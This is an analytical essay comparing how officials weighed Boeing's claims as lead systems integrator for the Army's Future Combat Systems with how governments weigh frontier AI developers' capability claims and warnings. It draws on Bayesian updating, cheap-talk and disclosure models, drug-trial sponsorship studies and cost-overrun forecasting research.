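# When to Discount a Vendor's Claims: The Lead Systems Integrator of Future Combat Systems and Frontier AI Companies

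## Interested claims and the two cases compared

A government often first hears about a new military technology from the company that wants to sell it. If the company says its system will change how armies fight, a defence official has to decide how much to believe, knowing that the company profits from being believed. The official may have no engineers free to check the claim and no rival product to compare it with. Ignoring the company isn't obviously safe either, since some technologies that vendors praised did change how armies fight.

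A claim is *interested* when the person who makes it gains if others believe it. An interested claim may still be true, since a company with a very good product also profits from saying so. Two cases, about twenty years apart, help show how much the speaker's interest should count. In the first, Boeing and a partner company helped the US Army define and run a vast modernisation programme called Future Combat Systems. In the second, a handful of companies that build the most capable AI systems tell governments and the public what those systems can do, and some critics set their statements aside because the companies are selling something.

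### Future Combat Systems and its lead systems integrator

Future Combat Systems (FCS) was a plan to equip whole brigades, each with several thousand soldiers, with new vehicles, drones, sensors and weapons linked by one wireless network. Boeing (2005) counted 18 manned and unmanned systems in the design. The vehicles were to be much lighter than the Army's existing tanks so aircraft could carry them to a distant war within days. The network was to make up for the missing armour by showing crews where the enemy was before the enemy could shoot. The Army meant to equip 15 brigades this way, about a third of its active force.

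The Army did not think it could manage developing all of this at once. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Defense Acquisitions* (2007) that Army leaders thought they had too few people, too little experience of building large information networks, and branches that did not cooperate easily. So the Army hired a lead systems integrator (LSI), a contractor that helps to define, manage and integrate a whole set of systems and has more say than an ordinary prime contractor. Besides developing a product for its customer, as a prime contractor normally does, the LSI acted as something like the Army's partner in running the programme and helped to shape the requirements. The Project Management Institute's article *Lead systems integrator* classes the role as a management approach, not a type of contract.

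Boeing announced in March 2002 that it had won the lead systems integrator role together with Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a research and engineering company. In May 2003 Boeing signed the agreement for the main development phase, with SAIC as its subcontractor. Jim Albaugh, who then ran Boeing's space and communications business, described the company as an "honest broker" that would look across the whole of industry for the best solution to each part. This was also an interested claim, because Boeing was vouching for its own impartiality. GAO put the development contract at $17.5 billion, with a possible fee of about $2.3 billion on top of reimbursed costs.

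On 6 April 2009 the Secretary of Defense, Robert Gates, announced that he would recommend cancelling the FCS vehicles, then the largest part of the plan, with an estimated cost of over $87 billion (Gates 2009, *Budget Press Briefing*). A Pentagon memorandum of 23 June formally cancelled FCS as a single programme (Robinson 2009, *DOD memo sets tone for Army's future after FCS*), and the Army moved some of the pieces into smaller efforts.

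### Frontier AI developers and their customers

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general AI models. A general model can write, program, translate and analyse documents, whereas an older system typically did one job. These companies offer the same underlying product in several ways. The public uses a chat assistant, free or by subscription. Businesses connect their own software to the model and pay according to how much text it processes. Governments buy access under contract, sometimes to versions adapted for secure networks.

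Military customers are now part of this market. The illustration to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* (2026) shows the logos of six technology companies with US defence contracts: Meta, xAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. According to War on the Rocks, a publication on defence policy, the Pentagon's AI strategy requires it to adopt frontier models within 30 days of their release, but left how to do so for later guidance. The strategy also created a board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not imposed by statute. Unless someone outside the company has already tested a model, an official with 30 days to adopt it may have little information beyond the developer's own account.

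AI developers' public claims also reach investors, which affects their motives. *against credulous ai hype*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, links Anthropic's published claims about an unreleased model to the company's approaching stock-market listing. Boeing also had shareholders, but FCS was one contract inside a very large business. When a company sells little besides its models, almost any public statement about them is also a statement to its investors.

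### Four kinds of claim

A *capability claim* is a statement about what a system can do now. In May 2006 Boeing (2006) reported that FCS equipment had worked in a field exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. Prototype ground sensors detected "enemy" forces and passed the information to command vehicles. The vehicles combined it with reports from soldiers and sent targets to an air operations centre, which directed strike aircraft. For the first time, the company said, the network had given ground and air forces a shared picture of threats in near real time. The claim was specific, and Boeing disclosed that seven stretched Humvees had stood in for the FCS command vehicles. The report was useful evidence that the early network software ran in the desert on substitute vehicles, but it fell well short of showing that a brigade could rely on the finished network in place of armour.

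Anthropic made a comparable claim in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026. This claim too concerns the present and has a definite meaning. But the company counted its own work, and an outsider can't easily repeat the count. Writing code is also only part of software development, as carrying messages between sensors and trucks was only part of what FCS had to do.

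A *forecast* is a statement about what a system will do, cost or be ready for at a later date. When Boeing won the LSI role, Ron Prosser, a vice president in its research arm, said the joint Boeing and SAIC concept offered the lowest-risk route to a first operational capability "in this decade". By 2007 the Army had set that milestone for fiscal year 2015. In its 2026 document, Anthropic forecasts that if the recent trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. A reader can accept every past measurement and still doubt that the trend will hold. Nobody can test a forecast when it is made, whereas someone with access to the system can test a capability claim immediately.

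A *promise of cost or schedule* is a forecast about the speaker's own performance, and a buyer can in principle hold the speaker to it. In August 2006 Dennis Muilenburg, who managed FCS for Boeing, credited the programme team with keeping FCS "on cost and on schedule". The press release, Boeing's *Future Combat Systems Team Successfully Completes Milestone Review* (2006), repeated the promise that the first equipment would reach soldiers in 2008. Changes to the programme weakened such assurances. The Army had restructured it in 2004 and adopted a new baseline in 2005, so "on schedule" meant on the latest schedule. The contract weakened them too, because it required only the LSI's best effort. GAO pointed out that the LSI would still recover its costs, and might still earn its full fee, if the result fell short of the Army's needs.

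Promises of this kind seem to matter less in AI sales, since most customers pay to use a model that already exists. Price is a partial exception. *against credulous ai hype* asserts that Anthropic, OpenAI and others heavily subsidise usage. If that is right, a government that builds its work around a model at today's price is relying on an unstated forecast about cost.

The two cases seem to differ most in the last kind of claim, the *warning of danger*. The closest thing to a warning in Boeing's FCS announcements came from an Army officer, Major General Charles Cartwright, who said in the 2006 release that troops needed the new capabilities "sooner rather than later". He was concerned about the danger of going without the product, whereas AI developers also warn about the product itself. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that AI might be moving closer to "autonomously designing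 and developing its own successor", and expressed both hope for great benefits and concern about where this leads.

Someone who thinks that frightening talk drives customers away will see such a warning as against the company's interest, and so as more credible than a boast. Some critics think the warning is itself a boast. The blog post *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (West Coast Stat Views, 2026) presents the document as a "scary-sounding" example of a familiar type of publicity. Which reading is right depends on what the company stands to gain or lose from alarm, and that can't be determined from the warning's tone.

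### Believing, discounting and dismissing

An official who hears one of these claims can believe, discount or dismiss it. *Believing* means giving the claim the weight it would have from somebody with no stake in it. *Discounting* means giving it less weight, in proportion to how much the speaker's interest distorts what the speaker says. *Dismissing* means giving it no weight, or treating it as evidence that the opposite is true.

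The Pentagon came close to simply believing the Army about the cost of FCS. The Office of the Secretary of Defense, which supervises the armed services' purchases, had independent cost estimates significantly higher than the Army's, but GAO found that it let the Army use its own figures in budget requests. The interested party here was the Army rather than Boeing, since the Army wanted the programme.

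People easily confuse discounting a vendor's claims with dismissing them, because both start from the observation that the vendor has something to sell. Gates's decision in April 2009 shows the difference. He recommended cancelling the FCS vehicles because he had no confidence in their requirements or the maturity of their technology, and because the design did not adequately reflect the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan. In the same speech he kept the first batch of smaller FCS equipment, intended for existing brigades, and asked for it sooner. According to the U.S. Army's *Gates address focuses on family, future, funding*, he said in a speech that parts of FCS had "already demonstrated their adaptability and relevance". Boeing stood to profit from both the vehicles and the smaller equipment, so an official who dismissed whatever it said would have had no reason to treat them differently.

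Keeping the smaller equipment did not mean believing in it. Francis (2009), in *Defense Acquisitions*, GAO's testimony to a Senate subcommittee that June, warned that the Army had so far tested stand-ins for the equipment it planned to produce, which could not show conclusively how the real items would perform. The Pentagon planned trials with soldiers for that summer and a production decision by the end of the year. Discounting works roughly this way in practice. Officials test the claim, and the result can raise or lower their confidence in it. Gates did not present his decision as a verdict on Boeing's honesty, so it illustrates discounting but does not prove that he reasoned this way.

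Critics of AI companies don't always distinguish discounting a claim from dismissing it. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, discussed Anthropic's claims for a model called Claude Mythos and concluded that people should "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims until they can verify them independently. That is very nearly dismissal, although outside checking would restore the claim. *against credulous ai hype* goes further, suggesting that Anthropic published claims without releasing the corresponding model in order to build excitement about something not yet ready. This reading is a stronger form of dismissal because it treats the announcement as evidence of weakness. The suggestion may be correct, but it needs support beyond the company's motive, because a company with a finished and dangerous model might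 also hold it back and talk about it.

### The analogy

The argument for treating AI companies harshly can draw on FCS. Boeing and SAIC stood to gain if the Army believed in the programme, and they oversold it. The Army believed them, spent about 60 per cent of its planned development money, and by 2009 still could not show that the concept would work. AI developers also gain when governments believe them, so on this argument governments should treat their claims as the Army should have treated Boeing's. The argument is attractive because the outcome of FCS is known, while nobody yet knows how most of the AI companies' larger forecasts will turn out.

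*Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), a history the Army commissioned from the research organisation RAND, traces many of the inflated expectations for Future Combat Systems (FCS) to officials who built them up before Congress and the public. People who had worked on FCS complained to RAND's researchers about a "propaganda campaign" that promised more than the programme could deliver. Because the Army paid for the study, a finding that embarrasses the Army deserves some extra credence. The finding doesn't clear the contractors, whose press releases were optimistic throughout.

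It is not obvious that the Army went wrong by trusting Boeing. Francis told the senators that the difficulties "were apparent at the outset". In 2003 only 40 per cent of the critical technologies were nearing maturity, although Pentagon policy called for all of them to be mature at that stage. The Army went ahead despite that policy, a problem that greater suspicion of Boeing would not have solved.

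The second half assumes that AI developers are in the position Boeing was in. They do share the basic incentive, but Boeing was helping to define a system that did not yet exist, for a single customer, whereas an AI developer usually sells a model that customers and outside researchers can try. That difference shrinks when a company makes claims about a model it has not released, as in the case that prompted *against credulous ai hype*. The prospect of a first operational capability within the decade was a forecast, and so was the idea that a network could make up for missing armour. For a defence official, the programme's failure on both is therefore better evidence about a developer's predictions for 2028 than about its report of what a model did last month.

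## How far a speaker's interest should lower belief

A critic who dismisses a vendor's claim because the vendor has something to sell is making an argument with five steps:

1. The vendor gains if the listener believes the claim.
2. Speakers who gain from belief tend to overstate.
3. The listener cannot check the claim.
4. So the claim carries no information.
5. So the capability is probably absent.

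Boeing and the AI developers gain when customers believe them, and speakers in this position tend to overstate, though overstating ranges from rounding up to making things up. Whether the listener can check depends on the claim and its timing. Even a vendor who overstates may be more likely to make a claim when it is true, in which case the claim still carries information. It is a worse mistake to conclude that a claim is false because it carries no information. If it carries none, the listener should keep the belief she held before the vendor spoke, and she may have thought the capability quite likely.

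Newport's call to "almost entirely discount" AI companies' claims is close to this argument, but it applies only "until we can independently verify what's actually going on". Newport therefore treats the listener's inability to check as temporary. His position also leaves out the argument's last step, because someone waiting for a test result has not concluded that the model will fail.

Newport did doubt that Claude Mythos was a great leap, but for other reasons. By Anthropic's own account, an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had already found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities. Mythos scored 83.1 per cent on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 66.6 per cent for Opus 4.6, which he read as solid incremental progress. He also cited security researchers who had examined the exploits Anthropic published. The first two reasons rest on Anthropic's figures, so in practice Newport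 gave the company's word some weight, at least where it made the new model look less special.

### What a claim is worth in probabilities

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a system can do a task, perhaps because about one in five comparable systems could. The vendor then claims that it can. The official estimates that this vendor would make the claim 95 per cent of the time if it were true and 60 per cent of the time if it were false.

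In 1,000 such cases, the system can do the task in 200, and the vendor says so in 190 of those. In the other 800 the system can't do it, but the vendor still says it can in 480. The official therefore hears 670 claims, of which 190, or about 28 per cent, are true. Hearing the claim raises the official's belief that the system can do the task from 20 to 28 per cent.

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Here it is 95 divided by 60, or about 1.6. Under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by this ratio. Odds of 1 to 4 become about 1.6 to 4, which is again 28 per cent.

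A disinterested engineer might make the same report 95 per cent of the time if it were true and only 10 per cent of the time if it were false. Her word would raise belief to about 70 per cent, compared with 28 per cent for the vendor's. That large gap is the discount for the vendor's interest, although the vendor's word still raises belief somewhat.

If the vendor is equally likely to make the claim whether or not it is true, the ratio is 1 and belief stays at 20 per cent. The economist Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), calls such a signal "neutral" and shows that it leaves every prior belief unchanged. For belief to fall, the vendor would have to be *more* likely to make the claim when it is false. With the two percentages swapped, 60 if true and 95 if false, belief drops to about 14 per cent. That could happen if companies with weak products talked loudly while companies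 with strong ones kept quiet, which is roughly the pattern that *against credulous ai hype* suggests may exist at Anthropic. The company's motive alone can't establish that pattern.

An independent test is much stronger evidence than a vendor's claim. If a system that can do the task passes 90 per cent of the time and one that can't passes 10 per cent of the time, a pass raises belief that the system can do the task from 20 per cent to about 69 per cent.

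| What the official learns | Chance if the capability is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor makes the claim | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 28% |
| Vendor makes the claim, and always would | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% |
| Vendor does not make the claim | 5% | 40% | 0.13 | 3% |
| System passes an independent test | 90% | 10% | 9 | 69% |
| System fails an independent test | 10% | 90% | 0.11 | 3% |

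The vendor's silence is far more informative than its claims. A vendor that claims capabilities so readily would rarely stay silent about one it had, so when it does stay silent, the official should think it very unlikely that the vendor has the capability.

Repeating a claim adds very little evidence. A vendor that has announced a capability once will announce it again whether or not the capability is real, so the tenth press release has a likelihood ratio close to 1 even if the first did not. Ten separate tests would add more evidence.

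An official's final belief also depends on their initial belief. The vendor's claim, with its ratio of 1.6, moves an official who begins at 5 per cent to about 8, and one who begins at 50 per cent to about 61. Two officials who trust a company equally can therefore still disagree widely about whether its claim is true. Some disputes about AI companies' honesty are probably about how surprising the claimed capability was to begin with.

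A test doesn't deserve a high ratio just because an outsider ran it, either. Newport reported that the security company AISLE had shown eight cheap models the flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had publicised, and that all eight detected it. A reader's comment under Newport's essay objected that AISLE had given the models the vulnerable piece of code, often with hints, whereas Mythos had to find it in a full codebase. AISLE itself, in a report the comment quotes, called the result an upper bound on what those models would manage alone. If small models would spot the flaw under those conditions whether or not Mythos was much better at searching, the result is weak evidence about searching ability.

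The result in the example depends mostly on the 60 per cent figure, which nobody can look up. Economists have studied what raises or lowers it.

### Talk that costs nothing

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it, where the action affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty. In equilibrium, when neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the sender gives an honest but coarse report, stating only which range the truth lies in.

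For example, suppose a vendor knows the quality of its system as a number from 0 to 100, with every number equally likely. The official wants to estimate the number as closely as possible, but the vendor wants her estimate to be 10 points too high. Exact reports can't work, because the official would subtract 10, the vendor would add another 10 to make up for it, and the numbers would soon mean nothing. But suppose the vendor can say only "below 30" or "above 30". The official takes the midpoint of each range, so her estimate is 15 or 65. A vendor whose system rates exactly 30 would like an estimate of 40, which is 25 points from both, so it has no reason to prefer either statement. A vendor with a better system does best by saying "above 30", and one with a worse system by saying "below 30". The vendor therefore gains nothing by lying, and the official learns which range the quality falls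 in.

The further the estimate a vendor wants is from the truth, the fewer and coarser the categories its statements can convey. Once the vendor wants an estimate 25 points too high, its statements convey no information. Crawford and Sobel prove more generally that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more similar, provided they settle on the most informative equilibrium. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's 2024 lecture notes, *Cheap talk*, full honesty is possible when both sides want the same thing, but talk conveys no information when their interests are directly opposed.

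A vendor's interest therefore justifies treating its claim as uninformative only when the vendor loses nothing by making the claim, nobody can check it later, and the vendor wants an estimate far enough above the truth, which in the example means 25 points or more. A salesman who works on commission and will never see the customer again easily meets those conditions. He'll choose whichever statement produces the higher estimate, so the customer learns nothing from his choice. A vendor that expects customers to try the product next week, and to cancel if it disappoints them, has a reason to want an estimate closer to the truth.

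The model is hard to apply because the official has to know how large the vendor's bias is before she can correct for it. If she thinks the bias is 10 points and it is really 30, she will mistake an empty statement for a coarse but honest one.

### Silence about facts a buyer can check

The theory's conclusion is quite different for claims that are easy to check after a sale. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold anywhere from none to 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples at home, and the law punishes lying, but the seller may say as little as he likes. Grossman argues that a sensible buyer who sees no label should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. By the same reasoning, "at least six"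 means exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Since buyers assume the worst that his words allow, the seller does best to tell them everything, even if he is a monopolist who will never deal with them again.

Milgrom reached the same result with a salesman who can conceal any of the data he holds about his product but cannot misreport it. He also considered a buyer who ignores whatever the salesman reports. The salesman then has no reason to report anything useful, so neither has a reason to change. Milgrom rejects this outcome because it seems unreasonable that a buyer would ignore even very precise information. The same objection applies to dismissing a vendor's claims, at least where they are precise and the buyer can check them.

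How far to discount a claim depends a good deal on how precise it is. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself "the best ulcer doctor in the world". Nobody can verify that, mostly because nobody knows what "best" covers. His medical school, class rank and number of malpractice suits are easy to verify, so a sceptical patient should ask why he offered the boast instead. An official can read a product announcement the same way, noting any missing checkable numbers that a vendor with a good product would surely have given.

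The argument assumes that disclosure is easy, that lies come to light, and that buyers know the seller has the facts. Milgrom points out that in his model the buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know", which real buyers can rarely do. An AI developer that leaves a benchmark out of a *system card*, the document in which it reports a model's test results, risks and safeguards, may have scored badly on it or may never have run it. A defence contractor may withhold a result because it is secret. In both cases "assume the worst" is too harsh a rule, though silence is still some evidence of a bad result.

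Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to absorb only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything he left out is no better than the weakest result he showed her. The same assumption is useful for reading a table of benchmark scores that a vendor picked. If the lowest score is 70 per cent, the reader should guess that the missing ones are at or below the equivalent of 70.

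In Grossman's model, the seller knows how good his product is, while buyers can observe failure but not quality. The seller offers a warranty, and buyers treat a partial one as an attempt to mislead them. That inference doesn't clearly apply to the FCS contract, which bound the lead systems integrator only to its best effort. In 2003 Boeing could not have known whether a network of that kind would ever replace armour, because nobody had built one, and a contractor may refuse a guarantee simply because it doesn't know whether the product will work. The Army should still have inferred from the missing guarantee that Boeing was unwilling to accept the risk of failure, which is worth knowing even if Boeing was hiding nothing.

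*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats models in which speakers can withhold information but never lie, and models in which they can lie freely, as opposite ends of a continuum. Most vendor claims fall somewhere between, since a false claim about a product exposes the vendor to lawsuits, refunds or embarrassment, but these penalties vary and often come late.

### Rival speakers

A buyer who can't check a vendor can sometimes rely on its competitors to do so. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) examine whether competition among interested speakers brings out all the relevant facts. They assume, like Grossman, that speakers give verifiable information. One interested speaker may be enough if the decision-maker is strategically sophisticated, knows which facts matter and knows what each speaker wants. If she is unsophisticated or ill informed,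 adding speakers is not generally sufficient. Competition can make up for her ignorance when the speakers' interests are sufficiently opposed, because each then has a reason to reveal what the other hides.

Each AI developer would like buyers to know the faults of its rivals' models, so comparisons between products should be fairly reliable. But all developers gain if buyers think AI in general is powerful and worth paying for, so a rival has little reason to contradict that claim. Vendors of other kinds of product, firms that sell checking services, and critics with a reputation for scepticism do have a reason to contradict it. AISLE has its own AI security systems, so it gains if people think Mythos is unremarkable. Its findings deserve a discount too, but hearing both sides should help most when their interests are opposed, as AISLE's and Anthropic's are.

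Competition can also make sellers less honest. *Trust me* (2022), an economics experiment, had sellers send messages to buyers about the quality of their goods, with and without competition between sellers. Sellers with poor goods lied more when they competed, even those who faced a heavy penalty for lying and felt guilty about it. Buyers did not adjust enough, and their beliefs and purchases were very similar with and without competition. The experiment is also some evidence against dismissing sellers' claims entirely. In theory every seller should have sent the same uninformative message, but participants acted as if the messages gave buyers information they could rely on.

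### Signals that cost something

Michael Spence, another economist, asked how a good seller can stand out when any seller can make the same claims. Milgrom cites Spence's 1973 work, which treats higher education as an attempt by talented workers to signal their talent to employers. Talented workers get more education than others, so an employer can learn something about a worker's talent from a degree even if the courses taught nothing useful.

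A signal is evidence of quality when it costs a strong company less than a weak one. Suppose a company gains $10 million if buyers think its system is strong. A demanding outside trial costs a strong company $2 million and a weak one $15 million, because the weak company would first have to rebuild its system. Only the strong company pays for the trial, so buyers can tell the two apart. If the trial cost each company $2 million, both would pay and buyers would learn nothing from it. Expense alone is therefore no evidence of quality. A lavish launch event, for example, costs about as much whether the product is good or bad.

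The same test applies to what people call statements against interest, which hurt the speaker if listeners believe them. An AI developer that holds back a model as a warning seems to lose sales by doing so. But a company with a poor model loses fewer sales this way, and Spence's mechanism requires the company with more to offer to lose less. This conclusion could change depending on what such steps actually cost AI developers.

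Grossman distinguishes his result from Spence's later model of warranties, in which many sellers compete and high-quality firms offer larger warranties than low-quality ones. Spence's buyers need to know how warranty size relates to quality across the market, while Grossman's need only ask why their one seller didn't say more. An official dealing with a single lead systems integrator, with no market to compare it with, is in the same position as Grossman's buyers.

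### Whether motive is a fair objection

A vendor can object that its claim is true or false whatever it hopes to earn, so bringing up its earnings attacks the speaker instead of the claim. Logic textbooks call this the *ad hominem* fallacy. Hitchcock's *Why there is no argumentum ad hominem fallacy* describes the "circumstantial" version as alleging a self-interested motive or dogmatic bias behind the opponent's position. Newport and other critics make this allegation about AI companies.

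Hitchcock denies that there is an ad hominem fallacy. Douglas Walton, a philosopher who spent much of his career on ad hominem arguments, thought that some are fallacious and some are reasonable. *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme* (Walton 2010) gives the example of a parent who smokes and tells her child not to. The child objects that she smokes too. Her smoking is a reason to question her sincerity, but it doesn't make her argument worthless, since she might have shown the child good evidence of what smoking does to lungs.

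Walton's "circumstantial" argument is about inconsistency between what people say and what they do, so it doesn't quite cover a financial motive. His questions for judging a direct attack on someone's character apply better. Does evidence support the allegation? Is character relevant to the discussion? Does the critic want listeners to reject the claim absolutely, even against other evidence, or only to give the speaker less weight relative to the total body of evidence? The last question distinguishes dismissing a claim from discounting it. Walton's example of a reasonable attack is a lawyer questioning a witness's credibility in cross-examination, because the jury has to take the witness's word.

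A speaker's motive matters when listeners have to take the speaker's word. When Boeing said in a 2006 press release that FCS was on cost and on schedule, readers had only the company's word, so it was fair to ask what Boeing gained by saying it. Motive stops mattering when a vendor supplies something listeners can inspect for themselves. Whether a mathematical proof is valid doesn't depend on who paid for it, and neither does whether a program can break into a computer. Newport reports that Philo Groves, one of the researchers who examined Anthropic's published exploits, noted that the attack on the Firefox browser worked only with certain common security features disabled. That objection would be just as strong if Anthropic had no commercial interest in its claims.

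Much evidence falls between testimony and proof because the listener can inspect it but the vendor chose it. An official watching a demonstration can see what happened but not how many earlier attempts failed. The vendor's motive matters when she judges how typical that result was, and she can use Milgrom's rule for selected data to roughly correct for the vendor's choice of evidence.

It is hard to give a speaker's motive only the weight it deserves. Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that biases, particularly unconscious ones, can make personal attacks seem effective even to people who recognise that the attacks are irrelevant. An official who has just read about a company's share price may find its test results less convincing than she should, even results she could have reproduced.

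### How much sponsorship distorts drug trials

None of the models gives the usual size of the bias. Medicine has the best evidence, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own drugs while governments and foundations pay for others. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a systematic review published by Cochrane, collected 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies with studies that had other sponsors. Two assessors judged every paper. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

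Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report favourable efficacy results (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37, 25 papers) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions (1.19 to 1.51, 29 papers). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first ratio as moderate in quality and for the second as low. The four available papers on harms were too few for a firm conclusion.

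A ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 of 100 independent studies favour a drug, about 64 of 100 sponsored ones do. A bias of this size can remove most of the evidential value of a favourable result, depending on where the extra favourable results come from. Suppose half the drugs in some field work, and independent trials favour 90 per cent of those and 30 per cent of the rest. A favourable independent trial then raises belief that a drug works from 50 to 75 per cent. Independent trials favour 60 per cent of all the drugs, so sponsored trials would favour about 76 per cent. If all the extra favourable results come from drugs that don't work, a favourable sponsored trial raises belief only to about 59 per cent.

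That is close to the worst case. Companies may also pay for trials of drugs that were more promising to begin with, which would raise the ratio without misleading anyone. Cochrane's reviewers still think there is a real industry bias that the usual checklists don't catch. Sponsored studies were no worse than others at randomly assigning patients to treatments or at reporting all their outcomes, and they were better at *blinding*, which means keeping patients or researchers from knowing who received which treatment.

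Later studies have had mixed results. *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies* compared 120 industry-funded trials with 37 others and found positive main results in 85 per cent of the industry-funded trials and 67 per cent of the rest. The gap was no longer statistically significant when the researchers separated trials that used an active comparison drug from those that used a placebo or nothing. *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates* looked at cardiovascular trials and found practically no link between industry involvement and the size of the effect. But industry had funded 88 per cent of those trials, which left few others for comparison.

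Industry sponsorship seems to distort studies' conclusions more than their measurements. Lundh and colleagues found that results and conclusions agreed 0.83 times as often in industry-sponsored studies as in others (0.70 to 0.98, from six papers). In animal studies of statins, a class of heart drugs, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* reported larger effects from studies without industry money. Yet the conclusions favoured the drug in 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies and in 21 of 28 others. *Does type of funding affect reporting in network meta-analysis?* matched industry-sponsored and other reviews that compare several treatments at once. All of the sponsored reviews reached favourable conclusions, compared with 80 per cent of the others, although the effect sizes did not differ importantly.

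This suggests discounting a vendor's interpretations more heavily than its numbers. "Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the merged code" is a measurement, which is harder for a company to distort than a claim about what the figure means for the future. The drug figures are probably too low for other industries, because drug trials follow published protocols and regulators read the results, while press releases get no such scrutiny.

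### Forecasts for large projects

Drug trials concern what a product does now, while the best-known evidence on forecasts comes from Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies very large projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, which he published in 2002 with Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, covered 258 transport projects. Planners had underestimated the cost of about nine in ten. Actual costs averaged 28 per cent above the estimates, with average overruns of 45 per cent for rail, 34 for bridges and tunnels, and 20 for roads. The estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years.

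They argued that honest error does not explain this pattern, because honest estimates should be too high as well as too low, and forecasters should learn from their mistakes over seven decades. They concluded that *strategic misrepresentation*, in which promoters deliberately understate costs to win approval, fits better. Flyvbjerg's later work gives more weight to *optimism bias*, the sincere tendency to expect one's own project to go better than most.

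Selection can make a record of estimates one-sided even without lies or optimism. Milgrom describes the "winner's curse" in auctions for oil tracts. Each bidder's estimate may be right on average, but the winner is likely to have overestimated, so winners are disappointed. Similarly, a government that picks the cheapest-looking of several proposals should tend to choose the one with the largest underestimate, and the overrun will look like deceit. Overruns alone therefore do not show that speakers who gain from being believed tend to lie, but they do show that a buyer should expect to pay more than the estimate.

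In Flyvbjerg's remedy, *reference class forecasting*, the forecaster finds a group of completed projects of the same kind, looks at how far their final costs exceeded their estimates, and places the new project in that distribution instead of reasoning from its own plan. In 2004 he helped develop guidance based on this method for the British Department for Transport. A rail planner who could accept an even chance of an overrun was to add 40 per cent to the estimate, and one who would accept only a one-in-five chance was to add 57 per cent. The adjustment is the same whether or not the promoter lied, so no one has to settle that question.

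The Army could have corrected its own estimate for FCS, as well as its contractors', by comparing the programme with earlier vehicle and network programmes. A forecaster judging a developer's prediction that AI systems will do weeks-long tasks in 2027 has to decide which cases are similar. She could use AI companies' past forecasts, extrapolations of other fast-rising technology trends, or predictions of automation in general. These groups have different records, and the vendor and its critics will each prefer a different one.

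## What Boeing and SAIC could decide in Future Combat Systems

As lead systems integrator (LSI), Boeing advised the Army on what to ask for, whom to hire and whether the results were good enough, and it had a stake in all three. How much the Army should have discounted this advice depends on who made the final decisions and whether anyone on the Army's side could check the advice.

### Why the Army wanted an integrator

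The Army planned to develop Future Combat Systems (FCS) in about five and a half years, which GAO noted was less time than a single weapon system typically takes. It had to design 14 major weapon systems at once and fit them together. At least 46 technologies were critical to the design, and most were immature when the programme began. As many as 170 other programmes had to deliver equipment that matched FCS in content and timing. Software controlled an estimated 95 per cent of FCS performance, and by 2007 the estimated amount of code had reached 63 million lines, more than three times the amount for the Joint Strike Fighter, a new combat aircraft.

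The Army's engineers knew armoured vehicles much better than networks. Running each vehicle as a separate programme would have required a full office for each, and the Pentagon's civilian workforce had shrunk by 38 per cent between 1989 and 2002, with many of the losses among staff who buy weapons. According to RAND, the Army thought it would need one to two years to fill its programme office, while the first milestone was 16 months away.

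Army leaders also believed that companies traditionally made much of their profit from production and so had less reason to try hard during development. An integrator that the Army did not have to keep for production could earn a good profit from development instead. The Army also disliked that prime contractors usually brought their own suppliers, so it wanted the integrator to hold competitions for the next tier of work, with the Army able to veto the winners.

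GAO called the arrangement a candid acknowledgment of the limits of the Army's workforce. But it thought officials should treat any proposal for an LSI as a risk from the start, because the proposal may mean the government is pursuing something it lacks the capacity to manage.

### Boeing's case for the role

In April 2003, a month before Boeing signed the main development agreement, Jerry McElwee, the Boeing vice president who managed FCS, argued for the integrator role in a PMI magazine. He described the government and its prime contractor in the traditional arrangement as "benign adversaries". By the time their product reaches soldiers, he said, better technology has often appeared, and the government needs another long contract to get it. He argued that an integrator could buy new technology as it emerged, and that private industry could do this faster than the government.

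No single company knew enough to build all of FCS, and McElwee repeated Boeing's promise to be an "honest broker" among suppliers. Boeing and SAIC had set up a website through which any company could offer its products. Because of firewalls, the two companies' own representatives had to use it as outsiders. McElwee also wrote that, in return, the government would have to give up parts of the buying process to the integrator.

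McElwee's co-author, Colonel William Johnson, was the government's project manager. His agreement adds little, even though he represented the customer, because his office wanted the programme to succeed as much as Boeing did. The article reported that the approach was "working well" several months in, when there was hardly any hardware to judge it by.

### Who had the last word

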